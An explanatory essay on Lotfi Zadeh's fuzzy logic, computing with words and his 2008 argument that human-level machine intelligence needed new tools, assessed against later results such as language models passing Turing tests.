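# Lotfi Zadeh on whether human-level machine intelligence is achievable

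## How did Zadeh come to think that machines needed a different logic?

Lotfi A. Zadeh (1921–2017) was an electrical engineer at the University of California, Berkeley, and the founder of fuzzy logic, a way of reasoning in which a statement may be true to a degree. In 2008 he published an article on whether machines could achieve human-level intelligence, meaning the ability to reason, converse and make decisions as people do with imprecise and incomplete information. He argued that AI would not achieve this with only bivalent logic, in which every statement is either true or false, and the probability theory based on it. He had thought otherwise in 1950, when he described a thinking machine that used those two tools.

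Zadeh came from Baku, in Soviet Azerbaijan, where his father was a correspondent for an Iranian newspaper. The family moved to Tehran in 1931, and he took his first degree there, in electrical engineering, in 1942. According to the University of California Academic Senate's *Lotfi A. Zadeh*, a memorial by three colleagues, he entered the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1944 and Columbia University in 1946, earned his doctorate at Columbia in 1949 and became a full professor there in 1957. He moved to Berkeley in 1959 and chaired the electrical engineering department from 1963 to 1968. His first act as chairman was to send a memo urging the faculty to give computer science priority. Some influential colleagues objected, but the department added computer science to its name in 1967. Seising and Tabacchi's *The webbed emergence of fuzzy sets and computer science education* quotes the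 1992 talk in which he told this story and admitted that he still did not use a computer himself. He became professor emeritus in 1991, according to *Lotfi A. Zadeh* on the engineering history site ETHW, and continued doing research at Berkeley until he died.

### The Electronic Admissions Director

In January 1950 a student magazine, the *Columbia Engineering Quarterly*, printed Zadeh's article "Thinking Machines: A New Field in Electrical Engineering". Newspapers were full of stories about "electronic brains", and Zadeh had recently moderated a debate on digital computers with Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Zadeh wanted to distinguish thinking machines from mere calculators, so he defined a thinking machine as a device that arrives at a decision or answer "through a process of evaluation and selection" (quoted in Seising, 2013, *Science Visions, Science Fiction and the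 Roots of Computational Intelligence*).

The definition excluded MIT's differential analyser, an analogue machine for solving differential equations, because it made only trivial decisions on its own. UNIVAC and BINAC, two new digital computers, qualified. Zadeh's simplest example was a tic-tac-toe machine that Robert Haufe had shown at Caltech. Its relays ranked the nine squares by strategic value and filled the best empty one. In Zadeh's general diagram, a processor sorts the incoming data, a store keeps some of them, a computer does any necessary arithmetic, and a "decision maker", which he called the most important part, weighs the results against criteria already in the machine.

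He then imagined Columbia in 1965, with its admissions office closed to save money and an "Electronic Admissions Director" in its place. Secretaries turn each applicant's file into a row of numbers for traits such as IQ and personal character. From these and the university's own records, the machine calculates the probabilities of events such as the applicant's failing. The decision maker then applies fixed rules. Seising (2011) reports two of them in *From Electrical Engineering and Computer Science to Fuzzy Languages*: accept if the chance of earning a bachelor's degree is above 60%, and reject if the chance of not passing the first year is above 20%. Zadeh thought machines like this might be commonplace in ten or twenty years.

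The Director therefore combines probability theory with yes-or-no rules. The secretaries do the step that seems hardest, giving a person's character a number, before the machine starts.

Zadeh closed by advising his readers that thinking machines would remain the work of mathematicians until electrical engineers learned the mathematics behind them, above all symbolic logic. He expected courses in mathematical logic to become as important to graduate engineers as courses on complex variables. According to Seising and Tabacchi, he was already interested in many-valued logics, which allow more truth values than true and false.

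### Doubts about the tools

Zadeh followed his own advice in 1956, when he spent half a year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton and learned logic from Stephen Kleene, who had worked on many-valued systems. Back at Columbia, he assigned two related doctoral theses, one on using many-valued logic to design switching circuits and one on error-correcting codes with more than two symbols.

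Zadeh dated his doubts about classical logic to 1961–63, when he was writing a textbook of system theory with his Berkeley colleague Charles Desoer. System theory studies anything with inputs, outputs and internal states, whatever its physical make-up. Zadeh recalled that his training had led him to believe that set theory and two-valued logic were enough to analyse almost any system, natural or man-made. While writing the book, he began to feel that the language of classical mathematics was "not sufficiently expressive" for complex systems about which people have only imprecise, uncertain and incomplete information. There is a parallel in his everyday research on electrical filters. An ideal filter would have a perfectly sharp limit between the frequencies it lets through and those it holds back, but a real filter's response falls off along a smooth curve.

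That account is a recollection, and recollections can make events seem neater than they were. Some evidence from the time supports it, though. According to the biographical note to Zadeh's *Fuzzy Logic* (1995), the abstract of a lecture, he wrote a piece in 1961 that called existing techniques of system analysis too precise for real-world problems and asked for a "fuzzy" kind of mathematics, although he did not yet know what it would look like.

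Zadeh had the idea in July 1964, while thinking about classes whose boundaries are not sharp. He was in New York for a conference, alone in his parents' apartment after a dinner engagement fell through. *Fuzzy Logic Is Not Fuzzy* (Dzitac, Filip and Manolescu, 2017) reprints his account from a 2011 memoir. He discussed the idea that summer with his friend, the mathematician Richard Bellman, at the RAND Corporation in California, and submitted a paper to the journal *Information and Control* in November. The paper received only one review, which was lukewarm. Zadeh believed the journal would have rejected it if he had not been on its editorial board.

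### Degrees of membership

An ordinary set has only members and non-members. In *Fuzzy Sets*, Zadeh (1965) started from classes where membership is less clear-cut. Dogs are animals and rocks are not, but he thought the status of starfish and bacteria ambiguous, and there is no exact height at which a man becomes tall. A fuzzy set is a class without a sharp boundary, and its membership function gives each thing a degree of membership between 0 and 1. For the class of numbers much greater than 1, Zadeh suggested a degree of 0.01 for the number 5, 0.2 for 10, 0.95 for 100 and 1 for 500. He called such a function precise, "albeit subjective". Somebody else might choose different degrees, and the mathematics would work the same way.

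In 1968 Zadeh described his own discipline, computer science, as a fuzzy set of subjects. Programming languages belonged to it to degree 1, automata theory to degree 0.8, and mathematical logic, which he had urged on engineers in 1950, to degree 0.6.

The usual operations on sets carry over. If A(x) is the degree to which x belongs to A, and B(x) the degree to which it belongs to B, then:

- x belongs to "not A" to the degree 1 − A(x);
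- x belongs to "A and B" to the degree min(A(x), B(x)), the smaller of the two;
- x belongs to "A or B" to the degree max(A(x), B(x)), the larger of the two.

When every degree is 0 or 1, these rules reduce to ordinary set theory, so Zadeh's theory generalises the classical one. Many familiar laws still hold when degrees fall between 0 and 1. For example, "neither A nor B" still equals "not A and not B", because 1 − max(a, b) always equals min(1 − a, 1 − b). The law of the excluded middle fails, because something that is A to degree 0.5 is "A or not A" only to degree 0.5, while in bivalent logic its degree is always 1.

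In fuzzy logic, truth and other properties can also be a matter of degree. For example, "Dana is tall" is true to the degree that Dana belongs to the set of tall people. Seising credits the name to the linguist George Lakoff, who discussed these ideas with Zadeh in the early 1970s. Zadeh later used the name in two senses. The narrow sense is the logic of approximate reasoning, and the wide sense, which most people in the field use, covers everything that uses classes without sharp boundaries.

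The Admissions Director's first rule admits an applicant with a 60.1% chance of a degree and rejects one with a 59.9% chance, although no estimate of a student's prospects could be accurate enough to tell them apart. A fuzzy set of "promising" applicants could replace this cut-off, with membership rising evenly from 0 at a 40% chance to 1 at an 80% chance. For a chance of p per cent between those limits, membership is (p − 40)/40. The first applicant's membership is then 20.1/40 = 0.5025 and the second's is 19.9/40 = 0.4975, so the small difference in their chances makes only a small difference in their membership.

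The 60.1% is the probability of an event that will or will not happen. The 0.5025 measures how well the word "promising" fits somebody with those odds, and it would stay the same if everyone knew the odds exactly. Zadeh insisted from the start that the imprecision he had in mind came from the lack of sharp criteria for membership and had nothing to do with chance.

The university must still accept or reject each applicant, and with only one criterion the fuzzy version gains very little, since ranking applicants by how promising they are puts them in the same order as ranking them by their chances. It makes more difference when there are two criteria. Suppose the applicant at 60.1% has a 22% chance of failing the first year, and the applicant at 59.9% has a 10% chance. Under the Director's two rules, the university should both accept and reject the first applicant, and neither rule applies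 to the second. Let "safe" be another fuzzy set, with membership falling evenly from 1 at a 10% chance of failing to 0 at 30%. The first applicant is then safe to degree 0.4 and the second to degree 1. By the min rule, the first is "promising and safe" to degree 0.4 and the second to degree 0.4975, so the second ranks higher, as an admissions officer would probably have decided. However, somebody has to choose the membership curves, and a different pair could reverse the order.

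### Precision against significance

Zadeh soon returned to thinking machines with this idea. In a typescript that Seising found in his office and dates to 1969, he wrote that the ability to handle information in fuzzy form distinguished human intelligence from machine intelligence, and that without it nobody could build computers that summarise text or translate well. At a conference in Bordeaux in 1970, he asked whether people could rely on computers to make medical diagnoses or decide on promotions and dismissals. He thought it "quite possible" that significant advances in AI would have to wait for machines that reason in fuzzy, non-quantitative terms. He did not claim that digital hardware made this impossible. A programmer could already store a fuzzy set as an array of numbers, which he considered a step in the right direction but not fully satisfactory.

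Zadeh made the general argument in *Outline of a New Approach to the Analysis of Complex Systems* (1973). He distinguished mechanistic systems, which obey the laws of physics, from humanistic systems such as economies, which depend mainly on human judgement and behaviour. Success with mechanistic systems, above all in space navigation, had persuaded people that the same mathematics would work on humanistic ones. Zadeh disagreed because of what he called the principle of incompatibility. As a system grows more complex, people become less able to make statements about it that are both precise and significant, until beyond some threshold the two qualities "become almost mutually exclusive". For example, an economist's forecast that unemployment will probably rise somewhat next year may deserve trust when a forecast to two decimal places does not.

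Zadeh based his remedy on his view of human thought. The senses send the brain far more data than it can use, so it keeps a summary, in labels such as "red" or "tall" that stand for fuzzy sets. "Red" is much less precise than a wavelength, but it is precise enough for most of what people do. Zadeh reasoned that if people cope with complex systems in this way, much of their thinking cannot rest on two-valued logic, and methods for analysing such systems should also tolerate imprecision.

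The principle is informal. It does not quantify complexity or significance, so nobody can say where the threshold lies or test whether a given system has crossed it. Even if people do think in fuzzy categories, the principle does not rule out a machine reaching the same judgements in another way. Zadeh was not recommending vague mathematics, however. He described the foundations of his approach as "quite precise", and he later liked to say that fuzzy logic is not fuzzy.

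### Soft computing and machine IQ

Zadeh had expected economists, psychologists and linguists to take up his theory. Instead, engineers used it, first in industrial controllers and then in cameras and washing machines. By the early 1990s many of these products combined fuzzy logic with other techniques, and Zadeh called the whole group of techniques soft computing. Conventional, or "hard", computing aims for precision and certainty, whereas soft computing starts from the idea that these take extra work and that a machine should do without them wherever the task allows. Zadeh often used parking a car as an example. Drivers find it easy because the final position can vary by several centimetres; if they had to park to the millimetre, they would need hours of measuring and manoeuvring.

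Besides fuzzy logic, the group included probabilistic reasoning, evolutionary computing (which improves candidate solutions by variation and selection) and neural networks, the technology behind today's language models. A neural network is a program made of many simple connected units, and the strength of their connections is adjusted as the program is trained on examples. Bonissone (1997), in *Soft computing*, presents these methods as complementary. Fuzzy logic and neural networks each supply something the other lacks. A person has to write a fuzzy rule such as "if the load is heavy, wash longer" and draw the curve for "heavy". A neural network can learn such a curve from data, but it stores what it learns as numbers that nobody can read as a rule. Zadeh valued the combination because it let products adapt and learn from experience, and he expected "neurofuzzy" products to spread into robotics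 and process control.

He described products of this kind as having a high MIQ, or machine intelligence quotient, and looked back on 1990 as the turning point in their development. He told the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's that he had lately been looking at "establishing" an MIQ, so at that stage it was more a project than a test with a scale. The idea fits his view that intelligence is a matter of degree and that attempts to define it in bivalent terms were bound to run into trouble. In 1950 he had ruled that UNIVAC was a thinking machine and the differential analyser was not, whereas an MIQ would have let him give each of them a score.

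## What did he argue in 2008, and how have his examples fared?

Zadeh made his case in *Toward Human Level Machine Intelligence*, published in the August 2008 issue of *IEEE Computational Intelligence Magazine*. In the subtitle he asked whether the goal was achievable and called for a "paradigm shift". *Acta Technica Jaurinensis*, a Hungarian university's journal, reprinted the article in 2009.

He began by saying that AI had made impressive progress in many areas since its official start in 1956, but not toward human-level machine intelligence. He thought anyone who had been forced to use an automated customer service system would agree. He recalled a headline from the late 1940s about an "electric brain" that would translate foreign languages. About sixty years later, translation software existed, but none of it approached the quality of a human translator.

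Zadeh had been speaking on this theme for some time. In May 2006 he gave a keynote in Bonn for SCS Europe, a simulation society, on computing with information described in ordinary language. That November he contributed *Toward Human-Level Machine Intelligence* (2006), a paper with almost the same title as the later article, to a Washington conference on AI tools. He also gave a plenary lecture with the same title as the paper, *Toward Human-Level Machine Intelligence* (2008).

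### The argument

The longer abstract of the article, which Zadeh published with the reprint, contains the argument in brief. It has four steps:

1. Two human capabilities stand out. One is the ability to reason, converse and make rational decisions when information is imprecise, uncertain, incomplete or only partly true. The other is the ability to perform a wide variety of physical and mental tasks without measuring or calculating anything.
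2. Machines cannot reach human level until somebody mechanises these capabilities and, in particular, the understanding of natural language.
3. AI's tools rest largely on bivalent logic and the probability theory based on it, and these capabilities are beyond their reach.
4. Significant progress therefore requires new tools. Zadeh proposed adding two methods, both of which involve computing with words.

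The second capability covers activities such as parking a car, riding a bicycle or following what somebody says. Zadeh explained in *From Computing with Numbers to Computing with Words* (1999) that people do these things using perceptions rather than measurements. Perceptions were his word for imprecise judgements of distance, speed, likelihood and so on. A driver sees that the next car is "quite close" and slows down "a little". Zadeh gave language a large role because he regarded a natural language as basically a system for describing perceptions. He thought a machine that couldn't cope with their imprecision couldn't understand what people say or write.

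The argument then depends on the third step. In *From Search Engines to Question Answering Systems* (2006), Zadeh had given an example of the difficulty: if Robert usually returns from work at about 6 pm, what is the probability that he is home at 6:15?

In bivalent logic, nothing about this evening follows from what usually happens. Probability theory can give an answer, but only after somebody has turned "usually" into a number and "about 6 pm" into an interval. If the sentence means that Robert has a 90% chance of returning between 5:45 and 6:15, and he then stays in, the chance that he is home at 6:15 is at least 90%. If it means that he has an 80% chance of returning between 5:30 and 6:30, the chance that he is home at 6:15 could be anything from 0 to 100%. On those evenings he might always arrive at 5:50 or always at 6:20, and on the others he might arrive before 5:30 or after 6:30.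 Both readings seem fair. A statistician could get a definite answer by assuming a smooth curve for Robert's arrival times, but the sentence gives no basis for choosing one.

Robert's case requires the first of Zadeh's two methods, computing with words or, more generally, "NL-Computation", which uses information given in natural language. Zadeh gave the audience in Bonn a similar problem: if most United Airlines flights from San Francisco usually leave on time, what is the probability that my flight will be delayed?

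He called the second method "countertraditional" and described it as a progression from computing with numbers to computing with words. It sounds much like the first method, but the two probably differ in their starting point, because in 1999 he had given two main reasons for using words. The available information may be too imprecise to justify numbers, as with Robert, or the task may tolerate imprecision, so that using words gives a solution that takes fewer resources or is more robust. The second method seems to fit the second reason. It runs against tradition because science has usually tried to replace perceptions with measurements. Zadeh quoted the physicist Lord Kelvin, who in 1883 called knowledge that one cannot express in numbers "meagre and unsatisfactory". Both methods depend on what Zadeh called the precisiation of meaning, the translation of a sentence into a mathematical form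 that a machine can compute with.

Zadeh never called human-level machine intelligence impossible. In the article he called it a challenge that was "hard to meet", and in the 2008 lecture he called it a "distant objective". He asked AI researchers to add to their tools without giving any up, and called this "an important step", which leaves open how many more steps there might be. He was also more cautious in the lecture about what had gone wrong, describing the conflict between precise logic and an imprecise world as "one of the principal reasons" for the lack of progress.

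The third step is much bolder than the rest. If it is right, more effort, more data and faster computers would not have been enough without new tools.

### A record of failure

Zadeh's evidence for that step was largely what machines had failed to do. In the 1999 paper he contrasted science's successes, such as sending men to the moon, with a list of failures. Nobody could build robots as agile as animals, automate driving in heavy traffic, translate as well as a human interpreter or write a program that summarised nontrivial stories. Economic models were unsatisfactory, and children still outperformed machines at many tasks. He thought the failures were most conspicuous in tasks that relied mainly on perceptions rather than measurements. In 2008 he added the Turing test, which he said no machine was likely to pass in the foreseeable future.

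The pattern was real, but it had at least two possible explanations. The usual methods might have been unsuitable in principle, as Zadeh believed, or they might have needed far more data and computing power than anyone had yet given them. In 2008, nobody could tell from the list alone which explanation was right. It is easier to tell now because machines do several of the things on it.

### The Turing test

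In Alan Turing's 1950 test, an interrogator exchanges written messages with a person and a machine, then decides which is the person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran it with 126 psychology undergraduates and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each interrogator had five minutes to chat with both the person and the machine on a split screen. The machines were three large language models, which are neural networks that produce text, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that follows simple rules.

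Two of the models, GPT-4.5 and LLaMa-3.1-405B, took part both with and without instructions to play a particular character, an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. Over 1,023 games, interrogators took the machine for the human at these rates:

| Machine | Undergraduates | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with character | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with character | 45% | 65% |
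| GPT-4.5, without | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without | 26% | 47% |
| GPT-4o, without | 17% | 25% |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% |

An interrogator guessing at random would pick the machine as the human half the time. Interrogators picked ELIZA much less often than that, so they were not simply guessing. When GPT-4.5 played a character, interrogators in both groups picked it significantly more than half the time, and so more often than they picked the actual human.

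Machines therefore passed the test less than seventeen years after Zadeh's article. It is debatable whether that was within the "foreseeable future", and very few people in 2008 would have foreseen it. The result is stronger evidence against his view that the existing tools could not pass the test, if language models are one of those tools.

It also covers only part of what he meant by human level. The median game had eight messages. Interrogators made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, and they most often based their verdicts on writing style. They were most accurate when they said something strange or typed a command meant to override the model's instructions. Some correctly identified the human because that witness did not know something any AI would know, so a model could also fail by showing too much knowledge. Small talk does require skill with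 vague language, since someone who is "kind of tired" expects a different reply from someone who is exhausted. But five minutes of it is little evidence of the ability to make rational decisions, which was the other half of Zadeh's first capability.

Later studies had similar results. The newsletter Popular AI (2026), in *AI passed the Turing test. The unsettling part is how*, reported that *PNAS* had published a study in May 2026 with the same 73% overall result for GPT-4.5, and that GPT-5 had also passed. Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues (2026) went beyond conversation in *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap*. They collected responses from 636 people and 37 AI systems on six tasks, including captioning images, associating words and estimating colours, and had human and AI judges try to tell the two apart in 72,191 tests. They found that the gap between people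 and AI was narrowing, which is a weaker result than passing.

### Translation and summaries

Zadeh had been pessimistic about machine translation and automatic summarising for years. In a 1994 interview in Dr. Dobb's, *An interview with Lotfi Zadeh, the father of fuzzy logic*, he said that translation had not made much headway and that summarising had made essentially none. He could not conceive of a program that would summarise a book, and in the 2008 lecture he still said that nobody could write such a program.

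Language models now do both jobs routinely. Zadeh's statement about summaries was absolute, so one competent program is enough to refute it, and there are now many. Some can read an entire novel and produce a readable summary within minutes. The summary may get wrong who did what, or give too much space to a minor episode, but Zadeh doubted that anyone could write a program to produce one at all.

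His standard for translation was a human translator or interpreter. Whether machines meet it is harder to judge, because that depends on the languages, the text and the person they are compared with. Machine translations between widely used languages are often good enough for professionals to use with light editing, but a poem, or a language with little written material to learn from, is a much harder test. His 2008 claim that no software could even approach human quality is no longer true, though machines can't be said to have caught up everywhere.

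None of this required a programmer to define "tall" or "usually" mathematically. Zadeh considered understanding language a prerequisite for human-level intelligence, and whether a language model understands what it translates is still debatable. Either engineers have mechanised understanding without his methods, or good translation needs less understanding than he supposed.

### Driving in heavy traffic

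Driving was one of Zadeh's favourite examples, and he made his most definite claim about it. In the 1999 paper, he gave four reasons for computing with words. One was that numerical computing cannot solve some problems, such as automated driving in city traffic.

Driverless taxis from the company Waymo now carry passengers through the traffic of several American cities.

The cars do this with an enormous amount of numerical computing. They use laser pulses to measure the distance to surrounding objects, and their computers use these and other readings to estimate where each car and pedestrian will go next. As Zadeh said, people drive without such measurements, but machines have managed to drive by making far more of them than any person could.

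Zadeh spoke of performing tasks without measurement or computation, so a defender could object that a machine that does them by computing reproduces the result but not the capability. Taken literally, though, that condition would also rule out his own remedy, computing with words, because a machine that used it would calculate with numerical degrees of membership.

### Do neural networks refute him or support him?

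The case against Zadeh begins with how language models learn. Jones and Bergen describe them as "connectionist systems", another name for neural networks, that learn from the statistics of language and from feedback. In the first and longest stage of training, the model reads a piece of text and gives every possible next word a probability. The training program then adjusts the network to make the word that actually came next more probable. Formally, it tries to reduce the sum of

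−log p(next word | the words before it)

over a vast amount of text. Suppose the text is "Dana is 190 cm, so she is very tall", and the model gives "tall" a probability of 0.6 when it reaches the last word. Using natural logarithms, the penalty is −log 0.6, or about 0.51. If an adjustment raises the probability to 0.8, the penalty falls to about 0.22.

This is ordinary probability over bivalent events, since the next word either is "tall" or is not. But the model learns a graded use of the word. Writers often use "tall" for a woman of 190 cm, sometimes for one of 175 cm and rarely for one of 155 cm, and a model that predicts their words well has to reflect that gradual change. Nobody gives it a membership function. Its probabilities are not quite degrees of membership, because they also depend on how common a word is and on what the writer was likely to mention. Still, the model can use "tall"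 sensibly, which was the purpose of having a membership function.

Zadeh objected to the logic and mathematics that people used in their programs. He had never regarded binary hardware as the obstacle, so it matters much less that the models run on it.

The best reply on his behalf is that neural networks belong to soft computing, the approach he advocated. He had counted them as part of it since the early 1990s, and in the 2008 lecture he listed "neurocomputing" and machine learning among its members. The AI he criticised was mainly the kind in which programmers write facts and rules in a logical language and the machine draws conclusions from them. Language models came instead from networks that learn from examples and tolerate noise and inconsistency, so on this view their success is a success for soft computing.

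Zadeh's argument has considerable merit. He doubted that explicit two-valued rules would ever give a machine a command of ordinary language, and the systems that eventually acquired one were not built from such rules. In *Interview with Lotfi Zadeh* (Blair, 1994), he also said he expected the future to involve fuzzy logic, neural networks and genetic algorithms (a form of evolutionary computing), and he encouraged people to learn all three.

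But the reply proves less than it seems to, because soft computing also included probabilistic reasoning and was broad enough to cover almost any learning system that worked. Zadeh also did not single out neural networks as the way forward. In the same interview he used them as an example of oversimplification, saying that people saw a close similarity between these systems and the brain when there was really "a big gap". A network need not resemble a brain to be useful, but he does not sound as if he expected networks to master language. The additions he asked for in the 2008 abstract were computing with words and the precisiation of meaning.

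The reply also creates a problem for the argument. By 2008, researchers had been training neural networks for decades. If these networks counted among AI's existing tools, the third step was false, at least for conversation, translation and summarising, because the tools could do more than Zadeh thought. If they didn't count, the third step may be true of the remaining tools, but the fourth no longer follows. AI did need something besides logic and hand-written rules, but much larger neural networks provided it without computing with words.

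Neural networks support Zadeh's criticism of logic-based AI but weaken his claim that AI needed the methods he proposed. Those methods could still have been "an important step" too, but that depends on whether a machine can translate a sentence such as "Robert usually returns at about 6 pm" into mathematical form and derive a useful answer from it.

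## How was a machine supposed to compute with words?

Zadeh explained his method to AI researchers in two articles for *AI Magazine*, "A New Direction in AI" (2001) and "Precisiated Natural Language" (2004). He called the underlying theory the computational theory of perceptions. The method has five steps:

1. Somebody puts the perception into a sentence, such as "Mary is young".
2. A translator reads the sentence as the answer to a question. Here the question is "How old is Mary?", so the variable is Mary's age, which the sentence doesn't mention.
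3. The translator writes the sentence as a generalized constraint, "X isr R", in which R limits the values of the variable X.
4. The machine combines the constraints from several sentences by rules, until it has a constraint on whatever the user asked about.
5. The machine turns that constraint back into words.

Computing with words is therefore a theory of reasoning from verbal reports. It would not help a robot judge Mary's age from her face.

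### Four kinds of constraint

The "r" in "isr" stands for a letter that tells the machine how R limits X. Four kinds matter most here.

- **Possibilistic** (no letter). "Mary is young" becomes "Age(Mary) is young". Suppose 30 belongs to the fuzzy set "young" to degree 0.7. For somebody who knows only that Mary is young, it is then possible to degree 0.7 that she is 30. Unlike probabilities, these degrees need not add up to 1, since 20 and 22 may both be fully possible.
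- **Veristic** (v). This uses the same number in the other direction. If Mary is known to be 30, "Mary is young" is true to degree 0.7.
- **Probabilistic** (p). R is an ordinary probability distribution. "Height isp N(180, 49)" means that height follows a bell curve with a mean of 180 cm and a variance of 49, which is a standard deviation of 7 cm.
- **Usuality** (u). "Robert usually returns from work at about 6 pm" becomes "Time(return) isu about 6 pm". The probability that he returns at about 6 pm is then "usually", which is itself a fuzzy set of probabilities.

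Precisiated natural language consists of the sentences that can be translated into such constraints. Zadeh accepted that some sentences could not be. He attached the rules of reasoning to the skeleton, or "protoform", of those that could. "Most Swedes are tall" and "Few professors are rich" share the skeleton "Q A's are B's", so the same rule works for both.

### Tall, blond Swedes

One of Zadeh's favourite problems runs: most Swedes are tall, and most Swedes are blond, so what fraction of Swedes are both?

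The first difficulty is counting tall people when tallness is a matter of degree. Zadeh used the sigma count, which adds up the degrees of membership. Three people who are tall to degrees 1, 0.6 and 0.2 count as 1.8 tall people. Suppose there are n Swedes, and Swede number i is tall to degree Tᵢ and blond to degree Bᵢ. The three fractions are then:

- tall: t = (T₁ + … + Tₙ)/n
- blond: b = (B₁ + … + Bₙ)/n
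- both: c = (min(T₁, B₁) + … + min(Tₙ, Bₙ))/n

For any one person, the smaller of the two degrees equals Tᵢ + Bᵢ minus the larger one. The larger one is at most 1, so the smaller is at least Tᵢ + Bᵢ − 1. It is also at least 0, and no greater than either degree. Averaging over all Swedes gives

max(0, t + b − 1) ≤ c ≤ min(t, b).

If t is 0.8 and b is 0.7, then c lies between 0.5 and 0.7. This is easiest to see with 100 people and sharp categories. Twenty are not tall and thirty are not blond. If no one is in both groups, 50 people are both tall and blond. If all twenty are among the thirty, 70 are both.

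But the sentences contain only the word "most". To calculate with it, Zadeh used his extension principle, which carries a fuzzy set through an ordinary function. If y = f(x), and all we know about x is that it is A, then each value of y is as possible as the most possible x that leads to it:

f(A)(y) = the largest A(x) among all x for which f(x) = y.

With two inputs, each pair of values is as possible as its less possible member, and y is as possible as the most possible pair that produces it.

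If "most" rises evenly from degree 0 at a fraction of 0.5 to degree 1 at 0.75, and stays at 1 above that, we can work out how possible it is that 30% of Swedes are both tall and blond. By the lower bound, t + b can be at most 1.3. The best pair is t = b = 0.65, because raising one means lowering the other. A fraction of 0.65 is "most" to degree 0.6, so 30% is possible to degree 0.6. In general, the best pair for c is t = b = (1 + c)/2, so c is possible to degree 2c up to c = 0.5, and to degree 1 above that.

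Zadeh wrote this answer as "2most − 1", because doubling each fraction in "most" and subtracting 1 gives the same curve. "Most" begins at 0.5 and reaches full membership at 0.75, and these points move to 0 and 0.5. The upper bound on c has no effect, since "most" doesn't rule out that all Swedes are tall or that all are blond.

Finally, the machine has to find the word or phrase whose fuzzy set is closest to this curve. English has no exact term for it, and "quite possibly half or more" is about the closest.

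Much of this may not have needed fuzzy logic. If "most" means at least 75%, ordinary arithmetic shows that at least half of Swedes are both. If it means at least 65%, at least 30% are both. If it means anything over half, we can conclude only that some are. Zadeh's curve includes all these results, so the user doesn't have to choose a cut-off, but each can be derived without fuzzy logic.

### Is Robert at home?

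The same principle gives a less satisfying answer to the question of how likely Robert is to be home at 6:15. Assume that the degree to which a time counts as "about 6 pm" falls evenly from 1 at 6:00 to 0 at 5:30 and 6:30, and that "usually" has the same curve as "most". Zadeh defined the probability of a fuzzy event as the average degree to which outcomes belong to it, weighted by how likely each outcome is.

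Suppose Robert returns at 6:00 on half of all days and just after 6:15 on the others. The later time counts as "about 6 pm" to a degree very close to 0.5, so the average is about 0.75 and "usually" fits perfectly, even though he is home at 6:15 only half the time. If the chance that he is home is h, the highest possible average is h + (1 − h)/2, or (1 + h)/2, the same formula as for the Swedes. Any chance from 50% to 100% is therefore fully possible, and a chance of 30% is possible to degree 0.6.

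So a machine can derive an answer from the sentence alone. Most people would give a more useful answer, that Robert is probably home, but they would be assuming that he doesn't habitually arrive at 6:16.

### What people still had to supply

Both answers depend on the curve for "most". If it reached degree 1 only at 0.9, the claim that exactly half of Swedes are both tall and blond would be possible to degree 0.625 instead of 1. In *Zadeh's Vision of Going from Fuzzy to Computing With Words*, Kreinovich describes two common ways to get such degrees. One is to poll experts and use the share who agree that a thing is, for example, small. The other is to ask one expert to rate how small it is from 0 to 5 and divide by 5. A finer scale doesn't help much, because experts can't meaningfully tell an 81 from an 82.

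The right curve also changes with the situation. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) presents the standard account in linguistics, in which "many" means more than some number that depends on the context. Twelve people are many in a lift but not in a stadium. Some differences in meaning don't show up on a curve. *VAQUUM* (2025), a study of vague quantifiers and images, cites earlier research on "few" and "a few". Both could describe the same number of guests at a party, but "a few people came" draws attention to those who came, while "few people came" draws attention to those who stayed away.

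Another difficulty is that translating a sentence can require knowledge the sentence doesn't contain. Zadeh did the translation by hand in his examples. In one example, Motoko has a son who is about 25, and the question is how old she is. To answer it, the machine needs a further constraint on the age at which women have children, which somebody has to think of and write down.

Zadeh acknowledged these limits in the 2004 article, writing that precisiated natural language was not meant for summarisation or text processing and worked best with a few sentences and short chains of reasoning. The Swedes example shows one reason: adding a third premise, that most Swedes have blue eyes, makes the answer much less informative. The lower bound becomes the sum of the three fractions minus 2, so it is now possible to degree 0.67 that no Swede has all three traits, and any fraction from a quarter upwards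 is fully possible.

This is hard to reconcile with the role Zadeh gave the method in 2008, when he still cited summarising as something AI couldn't do. He may have expected the method to develop. In 1999 he had described the theory as in its initial stages, with the human mind as its role model. But he had not shown how to extend the method from a few hand-translated sentences to a conversation or a book.

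### What others built on it

Some researchers formalized the idea within the theory of computation using automata, abstract machines that move from state to state as they read inputs. Mingsheng Ying designed one that reads fuzzy sets instead of exact symbols. In *Retraction and Generalized Extension of Computing with Words*, Cao, Ying and Chen adapted it to a machine that starts with only a few words. Their example is a gas cooker with three states: low, medium and high temperature. The inputs are "small", "medium" and "large" flows of gas, defined over five levels. "Small" includes level 1 to degree 1, level 2 to degree 0.5 and level 3 to degree 0.1. After the sequence small, large, medium, the cooker is at medium temperature to degree 0.7.

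Cao and colleagues showed how such a machine can also handle exact flows and words outside its list, though this takes many extra computations. An expert chooses the words and the transitions between states, from experience or intuition, and the researchers don't claim to have solved the problem of where the meanings come from.

Jerry Mendel, an engineer at the University of Southern California, worked on that problem. He and Dongrui Wu describe his "perceptual computer" in their book *Perceptual Computing* (2010). An encoder turns words into fuzzy sets, an engine combines them, and a decoder turns the result into a word, a ranking or a category. The encoder's fuzzy sets come from surveys in which people mark the range that each word covers on a scale. Since people disagree, a value's degree of membership in a set is itself a range, such as 0.8 to 0.85. Mendel and Wu designed the perceptual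 computer to help with subjective judgements such as choosing investments, a much narrower aim than human-level intelligence.

Kreinovich thought refinements of this kind were making a simple idea ever more complicated. Existing systems turned words into numbers, processed the numbers and turned the result back into words. He thought Zadeh's real aim was to do without numbers altogether, and concluded that "we are still far from this vision". Zadeh's own solution to the Swedes problem also fails to meet that standard.

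Zadeh himself added Z-numbers in 2011. A Z-number is a pair ⟨A, B⟩, in which A limits the value of a variable and B measures how reliable that limit is. Banerjee and Pal (2015), in *Z∗-numbers*, give the example of a journey that takes ⟨about half an hour, usually⟩. If p(u) is the unknown probability density of the journey time and A(u) is the degree to which u counts as "about half an hour", the pair means that

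∫ A(u) p(u) du is B.

This generalizes the usuality constraint, since B can also be "probably" or "definitely". Robert's return time is the Z-number ⟨about 6 pm, usually⟩, with the same difficulty that very different densities satisfy the formula.

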